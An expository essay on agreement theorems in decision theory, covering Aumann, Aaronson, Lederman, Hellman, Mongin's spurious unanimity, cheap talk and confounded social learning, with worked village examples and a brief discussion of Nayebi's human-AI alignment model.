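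Exchanging opinions can be less informative than exchanging evidence. If two people each roll a fair die in private, both have a credence of 1/6 that the numbers match, whatever they rolled. This is common knowledge from the start, so they learn nothing by exchanging credences, although showing the dice would tell them whether the numbers match. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. For example, if the dice are slightly uneven, so that every number has a different chance, each person's credence in a match reveals what she rolled.

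### How much talk agreement requires

Two people who have led different lives might need an impossibly long conversation to reach agreement. Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, expected to find this and proved the opposite. For two people's estimates to come within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, the number of messages they need is at most of the order of

1/(δε²)

This number does not depend on how much either of them knows. It applies to credences and to estimates of any other quantity on a scale from 0 to 1.

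An eavesdropper who shares the prior and hears only the announcements can see why. After Ann's first announcement, the eavesdropper thinks gardens 1–6 are equally likely, and so expects Bob to reply 1/2 with probability 2/3 and 0 with probability 1/3. The average of these replies is 1/3, which is what Ann has just said. For the eavesdropper, the announcements form a martingale. By the identity that Augenblick and Rabin stated for a Bayesian's credences, the expected sum of the squared changes between announcements cannot exceed the initial uncertainty, which is at most 1/4. If at each step there is still a probability of at least δ that the two people are more than ε apart, each announcement adds at least δε² to this expected sum, so this can happen at most 1/(4δε²) times. Agreement within 0.1 with 90% probability therefore takes at most 250 announcements, and agreement within 0.05 with the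 same probability takes at most 1,000.

Aaronson also showed that people can replace exact numbers with two-bit messages without changing the order of the bound. But his procedure for people with limited computing power takes time that grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is far from practical.

In the 2015 talk, Aaronson adds that people with a common prior should be unable to predict which way a friend will next disagree with them. Ann's expectation of Bob's next credence should equal her own credence. This holds for the eavesdropper, and for Ann whenever her announcement reveals which cell she is in. It fails in the dog example, where Ann has a credence of 1/3 and is certain that Bob will say 1/2. Still, an outsider should be unable to predict the direction of public disagreements, and Aaronson notes that almost all of them look predictable. For example, after a political argument,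 the more liberal friend is usually still the more liberal one.

### What else has to be common knowledge

Real people often know each other's opinions and go on disagreeing. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman argues that we cannot validly infer from this that they lack a common prior. The economist Stephen Morris described that inference in 1995: if rational people had a common prior, they could not disagree publicly, but they seem to do so all the time, so they have no common prior. Lederman replies that Aumann's proof also assumes that people have common knowledge of four things: which prior they share, that they all conditionalize, that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it, and that they all update only on truths. For each assumption, Lederman gives an example of people who have the same prior and reason correctly, but disagree publicly because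 they lack this common knowledge.

One example has six equally likely states, and state 1 is the true one. Arnheim learns whether the state is in 1–3 or 4–6, and Diotima learns whether it is in 1–2 or 3–6. They consider the proposition that the state is 1 or 6. Arnheim's credence is 1/3, and it would also have been 1/3 if he had learned that the state was in 4–6. Diotima's is 1/2. If she had learned that the state was in 3–6, she should have given the proposition 1/4, but would have mistakenly given it 1/2. Their credences are therefore 1/3 and 1/2 in every state, which makes them common knowledge. Neither person has actually made a mistake, but the disagreement persists because Diotima would have made one if she had learned that the state was in 3–6.

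People can also know something without knowing that they know it. Clarisse looks from a distance at one of six equally likely rectangles, and cannot detect differences of less than 0.6 cm in height or width. If the rectangle measures 10 by 10 cm, she can rule out 10 by 11 but not 10.5 by 10.5. If it measured 10.5 by 10.5, she could not rule out 10 by 11. So when she sees the 10 by 10 rectangle, she knows that it isn't 10 by 11, but she does not know that she knows this. Whichever rectangle she sees, her credence that it is one of the four with extreme dimensions is 1/2, while Walter, who hasn't looked, has a credence of 2/3. In Lederman's full version, the disagreement persists even if Clarisse has perfect insight into her own knowledge, because Walter cannot be sure that she does.

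Even people who think that reason permits only one prior may lack common knowledge of which prior they share. Lederman points out that the right prior could depend on unknown physical laws, or could be as hard to work out as a difficult theorem. Two people could then be sure that they share a prior without being sure what it is.

In the most familiar case, Yes is certain of a theory and would be certain of it even if it were false, while Maybe is unsure whether it is true. The theory is true, so neither has a false belief, and each knows the other's opinion. Yes gives credence 0 to the theory being false, and Maybe gives this some positive credence. They differ by exactly Maybe's credence that Yes is mistaken, so a large disagreement of this kind requires a large doubt about the other person. *Agreeing to agree* (Lehrer and Samet, 2011) cites a related result by Dov Monderer and Dov Samet.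 They replaced common knowledge of the posteriors with a weaker condition, common belief to a high degree, and found that this still limits how far apart the posteriors can be. Lederman is right that public disagreement does not prove that priors differ. But if two people trust each other's reasoning almost completely, these loopholes seem unlikely to explain why one is nearly certain that a policy would work and the other is nearly certain that it would not.

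### Whether a common prior makes sense

The assumption of a common prior goes back to the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued in the 1960s that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann acknowledged that the theorem might count as evidence against this assumption, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree. He thought the evidence was inconclusive because such people may suspect each other of systematic bias.

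The economist Faruk Gul made a different objection in 1998. A prior is easy to interpret if there was once a time when nobody had private information. In most applications there was no such time, and the prior is only a device for describing what people believe now, so it is unclear what sharing a prior would mean or why people should share one. Aumann replied that the common-prior assumption expresses the idea that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only" (quoted in Lederman).

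Later theorems let us interpret the common-prior assumption without referring to the past. Hellman (2012), in *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors*, reviews the main one, which several economists proved independently. If the number of possible states is finite, people's present credences are consistent with a common prior exactly when there is no bet among them that everyone publicly expects to win. A common prior rules out such a bet because the winnings and losses add up to zero, so a single prior cannot give everyone a positive expected gain.

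On this definition, people can have a common prior without ever having held the same beliefs. Hellman gives an example with eight states. One person starts by giving probability 1/9 to each of states 1–6 and 1/6 to each of states 7 and 8. The other gives 1/16 to each of states 1–4 and 3/16 to each of states 5–8. The first then learns which of the groups 1–3, 4–6 and 7–8 contains the true state, and the second learns whether it is in 1–4 or 5–8. Each now considers the remaining states equally likely, just as if both had started by giving every state 1/8, so the agreement theorem applies to them.

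This answers Gul's question about what a common prior means when there is no earlier stage, but it does not explain why rational people's credences should fit together in this way. Subjective Bayesians don't think rationality requires it, while the economist Robin Hanson argues that rational people can keep different priors only if they also disagree about where those priors came from.

### Priors that are almost common

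Hellman shows that economists have often exaggerated in defending the common prior by claiming that anything could happen without it. Many priors can fit a person's present credences, because those credences don't determine the relative probabilities of her cells. For two people, Ann and Bob, Hellman defines the prior distance as the smallest total variation distance between a prior that fits Ann's credences and one that fits Bob's. If this distance is δ, and their credences in an event are common knowledge, then those credences differ by at most δ, which gives Aumann's theorem when δ is 0.

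The averaging argument explains this result too. If overlapping cells link all the states and a person's credence in an event is common knowledge, every prior that fits that person's beliefs gives the event that same probability. The two people's closest priors differ by at most δ on any event, so their credences also differ by at most δ. The distance between priors also limits bets. If it were less than one in a billion, it could be common knowledge that two people each expect to gain more than a few pennies from a bet only if billions of dollars were at stake.

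New information never increases the prior distance, and Hellman proved that enough of it always brings the distance to zero. Suppose that a coin has landed out of sight, and that Ann gives heads 1/2 while Bob gives it 3/4. The prior distance is 1/4. If Ann looks at the coin, the distance falls to 0, because Bob's prior would have made her equally certain of what she sees. More generally, a person's credences fix the ratio between the probabilities of any two states that she cannot tell apart. Ann's ratios may conflict with Bob's, but new information splits each person's cells, the sets of states she cannot tell apart, into smaller ones that fix fewer ratios, and eventually no conflict is possible. With N people, D states and k cells among them at the start, this takes at most (N − 1)D − k + 1 rounds of new information, however far apart their priors were.

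### Many people and many objectives

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, combines the results of Hellman and Aaronson into a model of how AI systems could come to act in line with human preferences. An AI system and the people it works with probably won't share a prior about every task, so the model does not assume one. N agents have M objectives and exchange messages about each. They first talk until their partitions are fine enough to guarantee a common prior, and then continue under that prior until their estimates are within ε of each other for every objective, with total probability at least 1 − δ. If no task has more than D possible states, Nayebi gives an upper limit on the number of messages of the order of

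MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²)

The main obstacle is D, the number of states. A task that involves 30 independent yes-or-no features has more than a billion states. Nayebi also proves that, for some objectives, any method of communication needs at least on the order of MN² log(1/ε) bits, so agreement becomes impractical if the number of distinct objectives is enormous. Limited computing power and noisy messages make the upper limits much higher.

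The upper limit seems to need a further condition. Nayebi's proof assumes that agents' messages will keep splitting somebody's cells as long as the agents disagree. A common prior guarantees this, but without one it can fail. If neither Ann nor Bob has seen the coin, she can say 1/2 and he can say 3/4 forever. Neither has any private information to reveal, so no message can split a cell. Hellman's guarantee does not help here because it applies only when new information arrives.

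Even where the theorem holds, the agents agree only about estimates. In Nayebi's main illustration, a human and a robot have a function for each task that assigns every possible state a number from 0 to 1. They agree when their expectations of that number are close. In the version for agents with limited computing power, every agent must be able to evaluate the function in any state. The functions are therefore fixed before the conversation begins, and only the agents' beliefs about the state change.

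In the village, we could rescale Ann's and Bob's utility functions for the bypass to run from 0 to 1 and use them as the two objectives. Once Ann and Bob share a credence of 0.5 that the bypass would work, they agree exactly about the expected value of building it under each function, as the model requires, but they still vote on opposite sides.

Similarly, a robot that agreed with Alice about the expected value of her utility function would know how well a plan served her, but it would act on this only if it already aimed to serve her. Nayebi shows that the framework includes CIRL, an earlier model of a human and a robot working together. CIRL gives the robot this aim by defining its reward as the human's reward.

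## Agreeing on the facts while wanting different things

The theorems about belief do lead to shared preferences among people who already have the same utility function. Suppose that Ann's sister Dora has exactly Ann's utilities but starts from a different prior. As their forecasts merge, the expected utilities that they calculate for any act also come together. If P and Q are the sisters' credences, d is the total variation distance between them and U is their shared utility function, then for any act whose outcome depends on the events they are forecasting:

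|EU using P − EU using Q| ≤ (highest U − lowest U) × d

Going from P to Q moves a total probability of d from some outcomes to others. Expected utility changes most if all of that probability moves from the worst outcome to the best, and it then changes by d times the range of U.

In the earlier example of the coin with an unknown bias, the two forecasts were 0.17 apart after 100 tosses and 0.02 apart after 10,000. If the sisters had those forecasts and their utilities ran from 0 to 10, their valuations of any bet on the remaining tosses would differ by at most 1.7 after 100 tosses and 0.2 after 10,000. They might still rank two bets differently, but after 10,000 tosses neither sister could prefer her favourite by more than 0.4.

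The bound is useful only if utilities have a finite range. If a prize is worth a billion units of utility and the sisters' credences in winning it differ by one in a million, they disagree by 1,000 units about what the bet is worth. More tosses would shrink that gap, but if there is no limit to how good a prize can be, they may always disagree widely about some other bet.

Two people who agree completely about the facts can still assign different expected utilities to the same option if their utility functions differ. The gap is the average difference between their utilities, weighted by the credences they share. More evidence can change the gap only by changing those credences.

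### How shared evidence can end an agreement

The village is now considering a dam. Ann and Bob both assign a value of 0 to leaving the river alone. If a flood would otherwise have come during the dam's lifetime, the dam is worth 10 to Ann and 4 to Bob. If no flood would have come, it is worth −1 to Ann, who minds only the expense, and −6 to Bob, who also minds losing the valley to the reservoir.

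Ann's credence in a flood is 0.2 and Bob's is 0.8, and both favour the dam. They then study records from a thousand similar valleys, 300 of which flooded over a comparable period. If Ann started with a Beta(1, 4) prior for the flood rate and Bob with a Beta(4, 1) prior, both now have a credence of about 0.3.

| | Ann's credence in a flood | EU of the dam, Ann | Bob's credence in a flood | EU of the dam, Bob | Votes |
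|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the records | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 | both for |
| After the records | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.3 | −3.0 | Ann for, Bob against |

Their beliefs have merged, as we would expect from the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, and as a result they no longer agree about what to do. In the bypass example, shared evidence had the opposite effect and resolved a disagreement.

Whether Ann and Bob end up agreeing about the dam depends on how often such valleys flood. Ann supports the dam if her credence in a flood is above 1/11, and Bob supports it if his is above 0.6. If 70% of the similar valleys had flooded, both would still have been in favour, and if 5% had, both would have been against. They disagree at any shared credence between 1/11 and 0.6. These thresholds don't depend on the units we use to measure each person's utility.

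### Spurious unanimity

Mongin's *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2016) calls unanimity "spurious" when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. The Pareto principle, a basic assumption of welfare economics, holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. Mongin argues that this principle has no force when the unanimity is spurious.

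Mongin's main example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a richer, fast-changing neighbour. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people of the poor country want it. Some of them want it because they expect it to bring in so many foreign goods, people and techniques that their backward way of life will disappear. The others love the old way of life but think their country is too small to interest foreign businesses, so they expect the bridge to make life only a little more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin thinks the organisation should not treat this as a reason to build it. The obituary *Philippe Mongin* gives another example, in which two sides agree to go to war because both are confident.

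The simplest version has two people, two outcomes and an uncertain event. One person prefers the first outcome and gives the event a probability of 0.8, while the other prefers the second outcome and gives the event 0.2. They consider a plan that produces the first outcome if the event happens and the second if it does not. Each thinks this plan has an 80% chance of producing the outcome they prefer, so both prefer it to its reverse. If they came to share a credence in the event, they would no longer both prefer the plan. At a credence of one half, neither would care which plan they followed, and at any other credence, one would prefer the plan and the other its reverse.

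Slight differences in belief are enough to create such cases. Suppose Ann thinks a coin has probability 0.5 of landing heads and Bob thinks 0.6. Ann wants the village to build a playground, and Bob wants a pond. Both regard a wheel with ten equal sectors as fair. The village could build the playground if the coin lands tails, or if it lands heads and the wheel stops at sector 1, and build the pond otherwise. Ann gives the playground a probability of 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55. Bob gives it 0.4 + 0.06 = 0.46, so he gives the pond 0.54. Both therefore prefer this scheme to the one that swaps the playground and the pond. Mongin proves that under Savage's axioms for rational preference, there are infinitely many such cases whenever two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

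Mongin argues against the Pareto principle on the ground that preferences alone are not reasons. An observer who wants to respect people's judgement has to consider why they prefer an option, and in these cases their reasons conflict. Those reasons don't settle the matter, so the observer isn't committed to either choice. Mongin allows that a unanimous vote can still make a decision legitimate, because citizens' right to decide does not depend on their reasons. This distinction seems sensible. Ann and Bob may build their dam if they wish, but their first vote is weak evidence that the dam serves them both. If 0.3 is the right credence, Bob's vote was a mistake by his own standards.

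Economists have since looked for weaker versions of the Pareto principle. Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, trace this work to a 2004 paper by Itzhak Gilboa and colleagues. Their rule for group decisions counts a unanimous preference only when people agree on the relevant probabilities.

However, people who share the same beliefs can still support a policy for opposing reasons. In another version of the bridge example, everyone knows that the bridge will both destroy the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. A group that Mongin calls the cynics wants the traditional way of life destroyed but doesn't want the poor to be more comfortable, because they will then demand more say in politics. The sentimentalists want the poor to be more comfortable but regret the loss of the traditional way of life. If each group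 cares more about the effect it likes, both will support the bridge. Their agreement is stable even though their values are opposed, because there is nothing left to learn that could reveal the conflict.

### Agreement theorems for actions

Aumann's theorem covers credences, not actions such as votes. The economists Jonathan Cave in 1983 and Michael Bacharach in 1985 independently extended it to decisions of any kind. Under two conditions, people whose decisions are common knowledge must all make the same decision. Tarbush's *Counterfactuals in “agreeing to disagree” type results* (2016) states both conditions in terms of a decision function, a rule that assigns a decision to each possible body of information.

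One condition is the sure-thing principle. In Savage's original story, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Democrats would win the next election, and also if he knew the Republicans would. He should therefore buy it even if he doesn't know who will win. The other condition is that the people are like-minded, meaning they have the same decision function and would make the same decision if they had the same information.

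The proof follows Aumann's. Let M again be the smallest set of possibilities that is common knowledge between Ann and Bob. It consists of whole cells of Ann's partition, and because her decision is common knowledge, she makes the same decision x in each of them. By the sure-thing principle, the decision function also gives x for someone who knows only that the truth is in M. The same reasoning applied to Bob's cells shows that the function gives his decision, y, for this information. Ann and Bob share one decision function, so x = y.

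The last step fails if Ann and Bob have different decision functions. After they study the flood records, they have the same information and the same credence, and it may be common knowledge that she will vote for the dam and he will vote against it. Both obey the sure-thing principle, but her function gives "build" for this information and his gives "don't build". The theorem rules out this disagreement only by assuming that they would respond to the same information in the same way.

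Samet (2022), in *The impossibility of agreeing to disagree*, calls it essential that the people share the same interests, and gives the example of two doctors who both want what is best for their patient. If their interests differed, one person's decision would not show the other what to do. The same applies to one person at two times. A woman who knows what she will decide tomorrow, when she is better informed, has reason to decide the same today only if her preferences will not change.

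In a story Aumann told and credited to Bacharach, the assumption of shared values is easy to miss. Two detectives, Alice and Bob, trained at the same police academy and use the same methods. They investigate a murder together until five o'clock, when Bob goes home and Alice continues. If Bob knows whom she has decided to arrest, he should make the same decision, because he would have reached it himself with her evidence. But suppose Alice will arrest a suspect when she is 70% sure of his guilt, while Bob dreads jailing an innocent person and requires 95%. Then Bob can infer from her decision only that her credence is at least 70%, and he may have good reason not to follow it. For Bob to be right to copy her decision, their training would have to give them the same view of how bad a wrongful arrest is, as well as the same way of reading evidence.

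In 1990, the computer scientists Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum found another flaw in Cave and Bacharach's theorem. The theorem applies a person's decision function to information she could never have in the model. Tarbush illustrates this with a woman who takes an umbrella both when she knows it is very sunny and when she knows it is raining heavily. According to the sure-thing principle, she should also take one when she doesn't know which it is, but the model contains no situation in which she doesn't know. Tarbush repairs the theorem by adding hypothetical situations in which she is less well informed. Samet instead compares two people in the same situation, one of whom knows that the other is at least as well informed. Aumann and Hart, in *Agreeing on Decisions*, give another formulation for like-minded people that avoids the flaw. These repairs improve how the theorem represents knowledge,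 but they still assume that people decide in the same way.

Common knowledge remains important even when people share their values, because without it a group can agree on the facts and still choose the wrong act. In one of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it in private and put it back. One ball in ten is white, and both people happen to draw white. Each then gives probability 0.1 to the total number of white balls drawn being even, since that would require the other person to have drawn white too. Both would therefore bet against an even total. If they told each other their credences, each would infer that the other had drawn white, and both would become certain that the total was even.

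Taylor and Bosworth (2020), in *Agreeing to Disagree Politically*, try to extend the agreement theorem to politics without assuming that people have the same values. They accept that people who reason perfectly about the facts can still want different policies. They add a fairness requirement, based on John Rawls's political philosophy, that nobody should give her own values extra weight in public debate just because they are hers. A manufacturer who gains from a tariff and a consumer who loses from it should then agree on which policy is most justified, given what everybody wants. If it is common knowledge that everyone is rational and fair in this way, they cannot persistently and predictably disagree about policy.

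People would then agree on a fair compromise, though the manufacturer may still privately want the tariff. They would also have to agree on how to compare one person's gains with another's, which impartiality alone does not settle. Taylor and Bosworth defend their impartiality requirement by analogy with evidence, which a rational person doesn't trust more just because she found it herself. The analogy seems weak, because giving her own evidence too much weight will tend to make her forecasts worse, while giving her own values extra weight need not involve any mistake about the world, unless there are facts about what is valuable and she is missing them. Taylor and Bosworth acknowledge that a reader could reject such strict impartiality and conclude that people may reasonably favour their own values.

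### Whether choices can separate beliefs from values

The dam example assumed that we know Ann and Bob's credences and utilities separately. A standard way to find them is to infer them from choices. Savage showed that if a person's preferences among acts obey his axioms, they fit exactly one set of probabilities, together with a utility function that is fixed up to its zero and unit. But this uniqueness depends on assuming that an outcome is equally valuable to the person in every state of the world. That assumption can fail, since money may matter more to someone whose house has just flooded. Economists call this state-dependent utility. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane pointed out in 1990, according to Pivato and Tchouante, that without the assumption it becomes unclear which beliefs to infer from a person's preferences.

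The difficulty is that expected utility depends only on products. Suppose that P(s) is a person's credence in state s, and U(x, s) is the utility of outcome x in that state. If Q is another set of credences that gives every possible state some positive probability, then:

P(s) × U(x, s) = Q(s) × [P(s)/Q(s) × U(x, s)]

So a person with credences Q and the utilities in square brackets would make the same choices. After Bob sees the records, his credence in a flood is 0.3, and the dam is worth 4 to him if a flood would have come and −6 if not. Multiplying each utility by its credence gives 1.2 and −4.2, and many other combinations of credences and utilities give the same products.

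| Description of Bob | Credence in a flood | Value of the dam if a flood would have come | Value if not | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares Ann's credence | 0.3 | 4 | −6 | 1.2 and −4.2 |
| Shares neither | 0.5 | 2.4 | −8.4 | 1.2 and −4.2 |
| Shares Ann's values for the dam | 1/36 | 43.2 | −4.32 | 1.2 and −4.2 |

The values in the last row are Ann's 10 and −1 multiplied by 4.32. This only changes the unit, so the Bob in that row wants the same things as Ann. Bob's vote against the dam could therefore come from a difference in values alone or from a difference in beliefs about the facts alone.

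Watching how Bob responds to evidence doesn't settle the question. Before the records, his products were 3.2 and −1.2, which fit Ann's values together with a credence of about 0.21. On this reading, Ann and Bob began with almost the same credence and the same values for the dam, and the records then raised her credence to 0.3 and cut his to about 0.03. Every choice they made about the dam fits both this reading, in which they share values but their beliefs diverge, and the original description, in which their beliefs merge but their values stay apart.

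We could try to measure Bob's credence by offering him bets. Suppose that after seeing the records, he is indifferent between £70 if a flood comes and £30 if it doesn't. If a pound is worth the same to him either way, his credence in a flood is 0.3. But he would make the same choice if his credence were 1/36 and a pound were worth 15 times as much to him after a flood. Savage's axioms allow this. They require Bob to rank prizes in the same order in every state, but the prizes can matter more to him in one state than in another.

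One response is to choose one set of probabilities by convention. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accept that preferences of this kind fit many sets of probabilities, and offer an economic argument for treating one set as the person's subjective probabilities. This gives economists definite probabilities to work with, but a convention is not evidence that Bob and Ann disagree about values rather than facts.

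The problem also affects the diagnosis of spurious unanimity, though Mongin sets state-dependent utility aside. Ann and Bob's agreement in voting for the dam was spurious if Bob's credence was 0.8, but genuine if it was 0.21 and he shared Ann's values for the dam. Mongin acknowledges that the diagnosis depends on how we identify people's reasons.

In practice we usually know more about people than what they choose. Bob can tell us what he expects, and we can ask him to forecast floods in distant valleys where he has nothing at stake. If he says 30% there and 3% at home, we can ask why he thinks his own valley is so much safer. If he has no answer, it is more plausible that he thinks the chance at home is also 30%, and that he votes against the dam because he cares about the valley.

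## How different values can keep beliefs apart

Asking Bob what he expects reveals his credence only if he answers honestly. If he knows the council will use his forecast to decide about the dam, he has a reason to misstate it. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem avoids this problem by assuming both people see the same observations, and Aumann's theorem by assuming that their credences are already common knowledge. But people choose what to investigate, what to tell each other and how to act, and their choices depend partly on what they want. A difference in values can therefore leave people with different beliefs about the facts, even if everyone reasons correctly.

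### What a biased adviser can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a well-informed sender who advises a receiver with somewhat different aims. The sender's messages do not directly affect either party's payoff, and the receiver cannot check them. Economists call this kind of communication cheap talk.

Suppose the village builds the dam after all, and Bob has to set its height, from 0 to 10 metres. Only Ann has measured the river. Bob wants the dam exactly as high as her measurement indicates, and before she speaks he considers every height equally likely. Ann wants it one metre higher than her measurement indicates, because she cares less about the valley than Bob does. Each person's loss is the square of the difference between the height Bob sets and the height that person wants.

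If Bob believed any number that Ann gave him, she would add a metre to her measurement. If he allowed for this by subtracting a metre, she would add two. Bob therefore can't trust an exact report, but he can trust a vague one if the ranges are chosen correctly. Suppose Ann says only whether the measurement is below or above 3 metres, and Bob builds to the middle of the range she indicates, which is 1.5 or 6.5 metres. If the measurement is exactly 3, Ann wants a dam of 4 metres, which is equally far from both. With any lower measurement she prefers 1.5, and with any higher one she prefers 6.5, so she has no reason to lie. A boundary at 5 metres would not work, because with a measurement of 4.5 she would want 5.5 metres and would falsely say "above 5" to get a dam of 7.5 metres instead of 2.5.

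Wolitzky (2024) proves in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, that every equilibrium of this model has the same form. An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies that neither person could improve on alone, given what Bob infers from each message. For any two heights that Ann can get Bob to build, there is a measurement at which she is indifferent between them. She prefers the lower dam for all smaller measurements and the higher one for all larger measurements, so each message identifies an interval. At the boundary between two intervals, the heights that Ann and Bob want must both lie between the two dams. Those two heights are a metre apart, so the dams must be at least a metre apart, and only a limited number of messages can fit into the range.

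If we rescale the range to run from 0 to 1 and call Ann's bias b, the boundaries obey this rule:

next boundary = 2 × this boundary − previous boundary + 4b

Each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. With two intervals, the boundary is at 1/2 − 2b, which is above zero only if b is less than 1/4. So if Ann wants the dam at least 2.5 metres higher than Bob does, nothing she says can inform him. More generally, N messages are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

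| How much higher Ann wants the dam | Most messages she can credibly use | Bob's typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | 7 | 0.57 m |
| 50 cm | 3 | 1.26 m |
| 1 m | 2 | 1.76 m |
| 2.5 m or more | 1, which tells him nothing | 2.89 m |

Even a small difference in aims can lead to large errors. When Ann and Bob want heights only 10 cm apart, Bob still typically misses his own best height by more than half a metre. His ignorance hurts Ann as much as it hurts him, so both would be better off if she couldn't lie.

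The table shows the best case, but there is always another equilibrium in which Bob ignores Ann, so she has no reason to say anything useful. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) proposes a condition for choosing among the equilibria. As Wolitzky explains, the condition is that a sender with the lowest possible measurement would not gain by proving that she has it. In this example, only the equilibrium with the most messages meets this condition.

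Ann and Bob began with a common prior and have talked for as long as it was useful to them, but she knows the right height and he does not. This is consistent with Aumann's theorem because her credences never become common knowledge. The conversations that led to agreement about the lost dog depended on honest announcements.

People can sometimes communicate informatively despite a conflict of interest. Wolitzky gives an example from Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and wants the buyer to take either one. The buyer would not believe a claim that both are excellent, but the seller can credibly say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Wolitzky questions how robust such cases are, because a seller who earned slightly more on one good would probably recommend it regardless of which was better.

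### Choosing what to find out

Values also affect which evidence people gather. After studying the flood records, Ann and Bob shared a credence of 0.3 in a flood, which is above her threshold of 1/11 for building the dam but below his of 0.6. A further survey would raise their credence to 0.7 with probability 0.2, and otherwise lower it to 0.2. If the decision were Ann's alone, she would build either way, so the survey would be worth nothing to her. If it were Bob's, he would build only if their credence rose to 0.7, and the survey would be worth 0.2 on his utility scale. Only Bob therefore has a reason to commission the survey, although both would accept its findings.

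*Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2016) models an expert who chooses how much to learn about his own interests and how much about a decision-maker's. If the expert makes the decision himself, he investigates only what matters to him. If he has to advise the decision-maker, he gathers information relevant to both of them, because this reduces the losses from strategic communication.

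An adviser may also avoid learning things she would not want to report. *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018) shows that a sender reveals everything she knows if she can always choose to learn less at a lower cost, because gathering details she would then withhold would be a waste. Ann would then tell Bob everything she had found, but she might have made only a rough measurement. Their beliefs would agree, but both would know less than Ann could have found out.

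### Learning from the choices of people with other aims

People can also learn by watching what others do, since actions often reveal private information. This is easiest when everybody wants the same thing. *Social Learning Equilibria* (Mossel, Mueller-Frank and colleagues, 2019) studies large groups of people who share a prior and a utility function and choose between two actions. If everyone knows which action each of the others has settled on, they all choose the same one, and it is the correct one if private evidence can be arbitrarily strong.

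In *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning*, Smith and Sørensen (2000) dropped the assumption that people have the same preferences and found that learning can stop before anyone knows the truth, which they call confounded learning.

In one example, a new café is either lively or quiet. Of the people who walk past, 80% like lively cafés and 20% like quiet ones. Each person goes in unless she is at least 80% sure that the café is the wrong kind for her. She has a private tip about which kind it is, and she knows how many earlier passers-by went in, but not what any of them like. Tips vary in strength. A person who started from even odds and had only her tip would have credence p that the café is lively, where p has density 2p if it is lively and 2(1 − p) if it is quiet.

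Now suppose that someone who had seen only the record of earlier choices would have a credence of 7/9 that the café is lively. The next person will then behave as follows:

| Chance of going in | If the café is lively | If it is quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who likes lively cafés | 99.6% | 87.1% |
| Someone who likes quiet cafés | 28.4% | 78.2% |
| A passer-by whose tastes are unknown | 85.3% | 85.3% |

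People in both groups act on their tips, so anyone who knew a person's tastes could learn from her choice. But the two groups respond to the same tip in opposite ways, and at this credence the effects cancel. A person passing by is equally likely to go in whether the café is lively or quiet, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the public credence stays at 7/9 however many people pass. People keep receiving tips that would settle the question if they pooled them. Because nobody does, two people with opposite tips can look at the same long record and still disagree.

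The public credence does not have to start at this balance point. Danenberg and Wolitzky (2026) explain in *Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* that the public likelihood ratio against the true hypothesis is a martingale, so it must converge, and its limit can be a point where further observations are uninformative. In the café example, a public credence that comes close to 7/9 may settle there.

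Observers of the café share the record and correctly agree that about 85% of passers-by will go in. The premise that fails here is identifiability, as with the coin that might be lopsided or might be tossed by a biased machine.

Hidden values are only one cause of this problem. Danenberg and Wolitzky study people who have the same aims but see only the results of one another's choices. A parent may know how many local children fell ill, but not how many had been vaccinated. A moderate number of cases could mean a highly infectious disease and many vaccinations, or a less infectious disease and few. Learning can then fail when people's private information is precise, because precise information makes their choices harder to guess. Learning succeeds when private information is imprecise enough.

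### Predicting players whose payoffs are unknown

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) consider players who repeat a game indefinitely. Each player knows her own payoffs, has a prior over the others' strategies, and maximizes her expected payoff. The players' forecasts of the game become accurate if the true probability distribution over courses of play is absolutely continuous with respect to every player's prior. This condition holds if each prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning that it gives positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using.

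*Limits to Rational Learning* (Levy, 2014) traces this result to the Blackwell–Dubins theorem. The players' behaviour also comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a little by being the only one to change strategy. Levy shows, however, that the behaviour can stay far from every exact equilibrium.

Players can make accurate forecasts without learning each other's payoffs. Levy points out that if a player's actions do not depend on his payoffs, the others get no information about them. If Bob votes against every dam, Ann will learn to expect this without learning whether he loves valleys or hates spending money. Predicting his votes also gives her no reason to vote as he does. The model treats each player's payoffs as fixed, so only the forecasts converge.

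Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, show that even the forecasts can fail. Their example is matching pennies, in which two players, Ann and Bob, each turn a coin to heads or tails. If the coins match, Bob gives Ann a prize, and otherwise she gives him one. When the prize is always a dollar that both value equally, the only equilibrium is for each to choose heads with probability one half. Both can work this out, so each can correctly forecast the other's probabilities.

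Suppose the prize now depends on how the coins land. It might be an ice cream, a milkshake, a cola or a bag of crisps, and neither player knows how much the other likes each one. Suppose for now that they think only about the current round. If Ann is confident enough about Bob's next move to prefer heads, she will play heads for certain. If Bob predicts this, he will play tails for certain, which makes her prediction wrong. Both can forecast well only if at least one of them intends to randomize.

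A rational player randomizes only when both options have exactly the same expected utility. If Bob thinks that Ann will play heads with probability 0.127, he randomizes only if his utilities for the four outcomes make his two options equally good at exactly that probability. By any given round, he could have seen only finitely many records of play, so he could be making only finitely many forecasts. If his utilities could lie anywhere in a continuous range, the probability that they make him indifferent at one of those forecasts is zero. So in every round, at least one player makes a bad forecast.

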